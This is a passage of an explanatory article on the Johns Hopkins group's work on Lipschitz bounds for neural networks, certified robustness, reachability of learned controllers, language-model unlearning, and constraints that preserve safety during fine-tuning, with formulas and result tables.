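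The matrix condition leaves out the biases, which points to the same problem. If the second neuron's bias were 0 instead of $-1$, $f$ would be zero everywhere and a bound of 0 would be correct. The condition is the same in both cases, so if it gives a bound of 0 for one function, it also gives it for the other.

In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), Pauli, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the error with a two-neuron network that closely approximates the cosine function between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The network's Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled condition held for arbitrarily small bounds. They fixed this by allowing only diagonal multipliers, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer unaffected.

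The revised LipSDP paper makes the same change and drops LipSDP-Network. An appendix keeps the coupling for the case where one of the two inputs is fixed. The constraints then relate neurons at the one input that can vary, so they are valid, but the result only bounds changes from the fixed input. The paper leaves open how much this would improve the bounds. A later paper from Fazlyab's Johns Hopkins group, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), also uses diagonal multipliers.

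The code page lists LipSDP-Network as the most accurate version, without a warning about the error. Running the page's example would not reveal the error either, because LipSDP-Network and LipSDP-Neuron return the same bound on the sample network. Losing this version probably made little practical difference, since its number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons.

### The cost of large networks

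The main objection to these methods is the time and memory they need on large networks. According to Dathathri and colleagues, standard interior-point solvers for network verification take order $n^6$ time and $n^4$ memory for $n$ neurons, so doubling the network would multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16. LipSDP-Neuron's measured times grow more slowly, but it still took nine times as long when the number of neurons in one layer rose from 1,500 to 3,000.

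One response is to use a different solver. Dathathri and colleagues used one that improves the multipliers step by step and can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. It does not need to find the best multipliers, because any valid choice proves some bound, as $\lambda$ did in the LipSDP example. Each step takes about as much computation as a few ordinary passes through the network. The solver never stores the full matrix, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

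They tested it on convolutional image classifiers trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the share of test images with a proven correct label rose from 1% with linear programming to 88%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it rose from 6% to 40% with changes of up to 2/255. The gains are large, but the solver solves the earlier relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues, without DeepSDP's coupling across layers.

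Another response uses the fact that each layer connects directly only to the next, so most of LipSDP's matrix is zero. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use this pattern to replace the large matrix constraint with several smaller ones. This does not loosen the result, unlike splitting the network into blocks and multiplying their bounds.

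Better constraints can tighten the bounds without a new solver. In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) studied MaxMin, an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs. Sorting never increases the distance between two inputs, so MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1, but rewriting it with ReLUs and applying LipSDP gives $\sqrt{2}$. The researchers derived new constraints from this distance property and the fact that sorting preserves each pair's sum. These constraints give the correct value and need no more multipliers than LipSDP-Neuron does.

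*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes severe scalability problems for LipSDP on the deep, wide networks used in practice. It finds that LipSDP-based methods, even with smaller programs and faster solvers, are much less scalable than multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. Fazlyab's Johns Hopkins group has also developed other approaches, including faster Lipschitz bounds in 2023 and bounds based on Taylor expansions in 2026.

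## The Johns Hopkins group: training, verification, control and language models

LipSDP is too slow to run inside a training loop, which needs a new bound every time the weights change. At Johns Hopkins, Fazlyab and his co-authors gave up some accuracy to get bounds that were fast enough to compute during training. Later they also applied constrained optimization to language models.

### Group members and collaborators

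Taha Entesari co-wrote the group's main papers on robust training, verification and language models. Sina Sharifi worked with Entesari and Fazlyab on ReachLipBnB (2023), a verifier built on Lipschitz bounds, and on a 2024 method that bounds how fast a network's gradient can change. Jiarui Wang worked with Fazlyab on learned controllers. Entesari and Arman Hatami share first authorship of *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), and their co-authors include Rinat Khaziev and Anil Ramakrishna of Amazon.

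Aniket Roy and Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher in Fazlyab's department, worked on robust training. Navid Hashemi and Justin Ruths worked with Fazlyab on a local version of LipSDP, published in 2021.

### Training for a wider margin

A classifier's robustness depends on the input margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes. Common training losses increase the output margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the runner-up's, which can increase without making the classifier more robust. In the two-pixel network from the first section, multiplying both scores by ten would raise the output margin of the image (0.6, 0.4) from 0.6 to 6, but a change of 0.15 per pixel would still reach the point where the label changes.

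*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* builds the input margin into the training loss. Computing the exact distance at every step would take too long, so the method uses a lower bound:

$$R(x) = \min_{i \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}{L_{yi}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, and $L_{yi}$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $z_y - z_i$. Multiplying every score by ten leaves $R$ unchanged, so training can't increase $R$ that way.

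The minimum is not smooth and involves only one rival class at a time, so the loss uses a smooth approximation that depends on all the classes and never exceeds $R$. For each correctly classified image, the loss adds a penalty that shrinks as this approximation grows. Gradient descent can then widen the margin by raising the score difference or by making the network less steep.

The Lipschitz bounds come from a new method, LipLT, which splits each ReLU into a linear half and a remainder:

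$$\max(0, z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z|.$$

The slope of the remainder never exceeds 1/2 in size. In a network with one hidden layer, the linear halves combine into a single matrix, and the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\tfrac12 \|W^1 W^0\| + \tfrac12 \|W^1\|\,\|W^0\|.$$

This bound is never larger than the product of norms, $\|W^1\|\,\|W^0\|$, because multiplying the matrices first lets opposing weights cancel. For $f(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$, they cancel completely. LipLT gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 1, as LipSDP did, while the product of norms gives 2.

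With two hidden layers, the bound is the average of the four ways to group the matrices:

$$\tfrac14\bigl(\|W^2W^1W^0\| + \|W^2W^1\|\|W^0\| + \|W^2\|\|W^1W^0\| + \|W^2\|\|W^1\|\|W^0\|\bigr).$$

The number of groupings doubles with each layer, but a recursion computes the same average using a number of norms that grows only with the square of the depth. A graphics processor can compute many of these norms at once. LipLT is generally less accurate than LipSDP, but it works on much larger networks.

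Bounding each score difference directly also helps. On the MNIST network, multiplying a product-of-norms bound for the whole score vector by $\sqrt2$, as in LipSDP's guarantee, gave a constant of about 2,760. Applying LipLT to each pair of classes gave an average constant of 64, so the same score difference certifies a distance about 43 times as large.

The table compares the trained networks with the strongest competing networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that provably keep that label under every allowed perturbation. The perturbations have a Euclidean length of up to 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on the other two datasets.

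| Data | Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fazlyab's group | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| MNIST | Local-Lip | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fazlyab's group | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL, a much larger network | 71.1 | – | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local-Lip with MaxMin | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fazlyab's group | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
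| Tiny-ImageNet | Local-Lip with MaxMin | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |

The method has a clear lead on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it beats a network of similar size by 3.5 points and a much larger one by less than half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet it is more than five points behind the best competing method, and its ordinary accuracy is 13 points lower, although the paper describes the result as on par with the state of the art. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so there are 19,900 pairs to bound, compared with 45 for ten classes. The paper lists the computation required for many classes as a limitation, along with the need to tune hyperparameters by hand.

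On MNIST, accuracy under attack is about 25 points higher than certified accuracy. The attack did not change the label of the digits that make up this difference, but the method could not prove that no other attack would.

### Taylor bounds for smooth networks

A global Lipschitz constant reflects a network's steepest slope anywhere, even when the network is flat around the input of interest. HiTaB, a 2026 verification method by Entesari and Fazlyab, also uses the network's slope and curvature at the center of the input region. It applies to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU, whose second derivative doesn't exist at zero.

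Let $f$ be one output of the network and let the input move by at most $\varepsilon$ from the center. HiTaB computes three upper limits on how far $f$ can rise:

$$B_0 = L_f\,\varepsilon, \qquad B_1 = \|\nabla f\|\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla f}\,\varepsilon^2,$$

$$B_2 = \|\nabla f\|\,\varepsilon + \tfrac12 \lambda_+\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac16 L_{\nabla^2 f}\,\varepsilon^3.$$

The zeroth-order bound $B_0$ uses only the Lipschitz constant $L_f$. The first-order bound $B_1$ starts from the slope at the center and allows for the greatest curvature anywhere, $L_{\nabla f}$. The second-order bound $B_2$ also uses the curvature at the center through $\lambda_+$, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The last term of $B_2$ allows for changes in the Hessian, whose Lipschitz constant is $L_{\nabla^2 f}$.

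Suppose that $L_f = 2$, the gradient at the center has length 0.5, $L_{\nabla f} = 4$, the top Hessian eigenvalue is 1 and $L_{\nabla^2 f} = 6$. The three limits are then:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Zeroth-order | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The second-order bound is lowest up to a radius of 1, and beyond that the simplest bound is lowest. HiTaB keeps whichever is lowest. This adds almost no computation, since the quantities needed for the simpler bounds are already available.

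The hard part is bounding $L_{\nabla^2 f}$, which Entesari and Fazlyab do layer by layer. The chain rule expresses each layer's Hessian through products of derivatives from that layer and the one before. If two factors never exceed $A$ and $B$ in size and change at rates of at most $a$ and $b$, their product changes at a rate of at most $Ab + Ba$. Repeating this step through the network gives a valid upper bound, though each repetition can make it looser. The Lipschitz constants needed for the calculation come from LipLT.

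If the bound is too loose, HiTaB uses branch and bound, which divides the input region into smaller boxes and bounds each separately. Halving a box's dimensions cuts the cubic term in $B_2$ to an eighth but only halves $B_0$.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HiTaB on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. A small tanh network imitated a model predictive controller that steers the drone to a target between two spherical obstacles. They bounded the drone's reachable states over ten steps, or one second, and compared HiTaB with an earlier first-order method by Sharifi and Fazlyab.

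| Tolerance | Method | Boxes examined | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First-order | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 | 109 |
| 0.001 | First-order | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 | 531 |

At the looser tolerance, HiTaB is about three times as fast as the first-order method. At the tighter one, it still examines far fewer boxes, but the time difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Each box takes more computation because HiTaB needs the Hessian and its top eigenvalue. The first-order method uses a local limit on curvature that becomes more accurate as the boxes shrink, which may explain why it catches up. HiTaB currently runs on a CPU, so a GPU version could change the timings. The comparison also covers only one six-variable system with a small network, so it provides little evidence about larger systems.

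### Learned controllers

Reachability analysis covers a limited time, whereas a Lyapunov function can prove that a system eventually settles. Finding one by hand is often hard, so some researchers train a neural network to serve as one. Wang and Fazlyab worked on this in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*. In actor-critic training, one network chooses the actions and another evaluates them. Physics-informed training penalizes a network for departing from a known equation. Training checks only sampled states, so a learned Lyapunov function still needs a separate proof that it decreases everywhere it should. Another safeguard, the safety filter, changes a controller's command only if the command would lead out of a safe set, and then makes the smallest correction that prevents this. Fazlyab later used the same idea in training language models.

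### Unlearning in language models

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds specific training data or knowledge, for example because the data is private or under copyright. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this takes a great deal of computation for a large language model. Most methods that avoid full retraining minimize a weighted sum of two losses, one for forgetting and one for retaining everything else. The right weight is hard to choose in advance, and a fixed weight does not explicitly limit how much the retained knowledge is damaged.

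Entesari and colleagues make forgetting the objective and retention a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{original}}).$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, the fraction by which the retention loss may rise. The algorithm does minimize a weighted sum, but it adjusts the weight $\lambda$, called the dual variable, as it goes:

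$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \text{limit})\bigr).$$

If the limit is 1.1 and the retention loss reaches 1.3, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 times the step size $\eta$, and the next updates put more weight on retention. When the loss is below 1.1, $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero, and the updates put more weight on forgetting. In control theory, this is integral feedback, which responds to the accumulated error. The algorithm first trains the model for a while with $\lambda$ fixed, then alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$.

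The forgetting loss acts on the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token (a word or part of one). For each token in an answer the model should forget, the loss squares the difference between the highest logit and the average. With three possible tokens and logits of 5, 1 and 0, the loss is $(5-2)^2 = 9$. It reaches zero only when all the logits are equal, which makes every token equally likely.

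The obvious alternative, making the correct answer as unlikely as possible, has no lower limit and often makes training unstable. Maximizing entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, also leads to uniform guessing, but its gradient becomes very weak near that point. The gradient of Entesari and colleagues' loss also goes to zero as the logits even out, but much later, although they say the loss avoids vanishing gradients. If one logit stands out by a small $\delta$ among $V$ tokens, the gradient of their loss is about $2\delta$, compared with about $\delta/V$ for entropy, and $V$ can exceed 100,000.

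The theory behind the dual variable assumes that both losses are convex over a convex set of possible models. Under that assumption, solving for the best $\lambda$ also solves the original constrained problem. The losses are convex in the model's outputs, but those outputs depend on billions of weights in a nonconvex way. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence may fail for real models, but argue that large networks are expressive enough for it to hold approximately. There is therefore no proof that the algorithm reaches the best trade-off, or even that the final model meets the constraint.

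They first tested it on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, where the model had to forget a tenth of the data. Forget success combines the likelihood of the original answers, how much the model's text overlaps with them, and the likelihood of correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Both measures in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Retrained: utility / forget success | Fazlyab's group: utility / forget success | Best rival's forget success |
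|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.590 / 0.691 | 0.602 / 0.740 | 0.689 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.645 / 0.694 | 0.680 / 0.914 | 0.676 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.649 / 0.693 | 0.725 / 0.960 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.642 / 0.670 | 0.602 / 0.933 | 0.744 |

The method has the highest forget success on all four models and the best utility of any unlearning method on three of them. The competing methods all used a balance weight fixed at 1, so tuning it might narrow the gap.

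A forget success well above the retrained model's is a mixed result. The retrained model never saw the data, so it shows how a model without that knowledge behaves. Entesari and colleagues warn that forgetting beyond that point can make it easier for an attacker to restore the knowledge, and they did not test such attacks. A language model used as a judge also rated their 8B model's fluency 7.7 out of 10, against 9.8 for the retrained model. The researchers attribute the lower score to incoherent answers about the forgotten authors.

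MUSE-News, which uses real BBC articles, was harder. ROUGE scores measure overlap with reference text, so they should be high for retained material and low for forgotten material. On Llama 2 7B, the method cut the forget score from 0.610 to 0.290, close to the retrained model's 0.250, but the retain score also fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of any method tested. The constraint limits the retention loss during training, but this evidently does not protect this measure of knowledge. On Llama 2 13B, the method scored 0.452 for retention and 0.289 for forgetting. GradDiff, a simple weighted method, was better on both, at 0.488 and 0.287.

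Unlearning metrics can also be misleading. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to remove 1% of the TOFU benchmark from Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality, the benchmark's standard score, improved from $-20.73$ to $-5.03$, where 0 is ideal, but the model still repeated answers from the forget set word for word. The score was computed using paraphrased answers, and it fell to $-31.05$ when computed using the original wording.

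Cho and colleagues propose comparing the full range of an unlearned model's likely answers with those of a model retrained without the data. By that measure, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. Cho and colleagues did not test the Johns Hopkins method. That method's forget success score includes overlap with the original answers, so the score would detect word-for-word repetition. But the method would probably do badly on their comparison, because it is designed to produce uniform guessing, while a model that never saw the data usually gives a fluent wrong answer.

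Entesari and colleagues found a related problem in their own results. On Llama 3.1 8B, GradDiff produced no text when asked about forgotten authors. It got 0 for forget success and a perfect 10 for forgetting from the language model judge.

### Safety during fine-tuning

Fazlyab's published positions on AI safety are technical. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) argue that developers who fine-tune a language model (train it further on new data) should limit how many safety examples it gets worse on, instead of how much it worsens on average. If the loss rises by 1.0 on 10 of 100 safety examples and stays the same on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.1, even though the model has become much worse on those 10.

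Their method allows at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the safety examples to worsen by more than a threshold $\tau$. Counting violations gives a function that jumps, which gradient methods can't handle, so they replace the count with a smooth-enough upper bound. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 5% and $\tau$ is 0.1. With those settings, the constraint simplifies to

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0, \Delta_i) \le 0.005,$$

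where $\Delta_i$ is the increase in loss on example $i$. This is an average after all, but one in which improvements on some examples can't offset harm on others. It does guarantee the 5% limit on the safety dataset, and it is much stricter than that limit alone.

A safety filter enforces the constraint during training. Suppose a model has two parameters, fine-tuning calls for a step in the direction (1, 1), and the constraint is at its limit and rises in the direction (0, 1). The filter removes the second component and leaves (1, 0). It doesn't change a step that already satisfies its condition. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches, so violations remain possible. Computing the extra gradient also roughly doubles the time per step.

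In the main tests, half the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 3.5 4B gave harmful responses to 35% of test prompts. After fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment, it did so for 55% without the filter and 34% with it, and task accuracy was similar, at 97% and 96%. After fine-tuning on grade-school math, the harmful response rate was 64% without the filter and 36% with it, but math accuracy was 63% without the filter and 27% with it, compared with 17% before fine-tuning.

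The method preserves whatever level of safety the model has when fine-tuning begins. The preliminary safety training had raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful responses from 55% to 79%, and the filtered models stayed between 78% and 79%. Entesari and Fazlyab measure safety by the loss on a fixed set of approved answers and suggest that future versions score the model's own responses instead.
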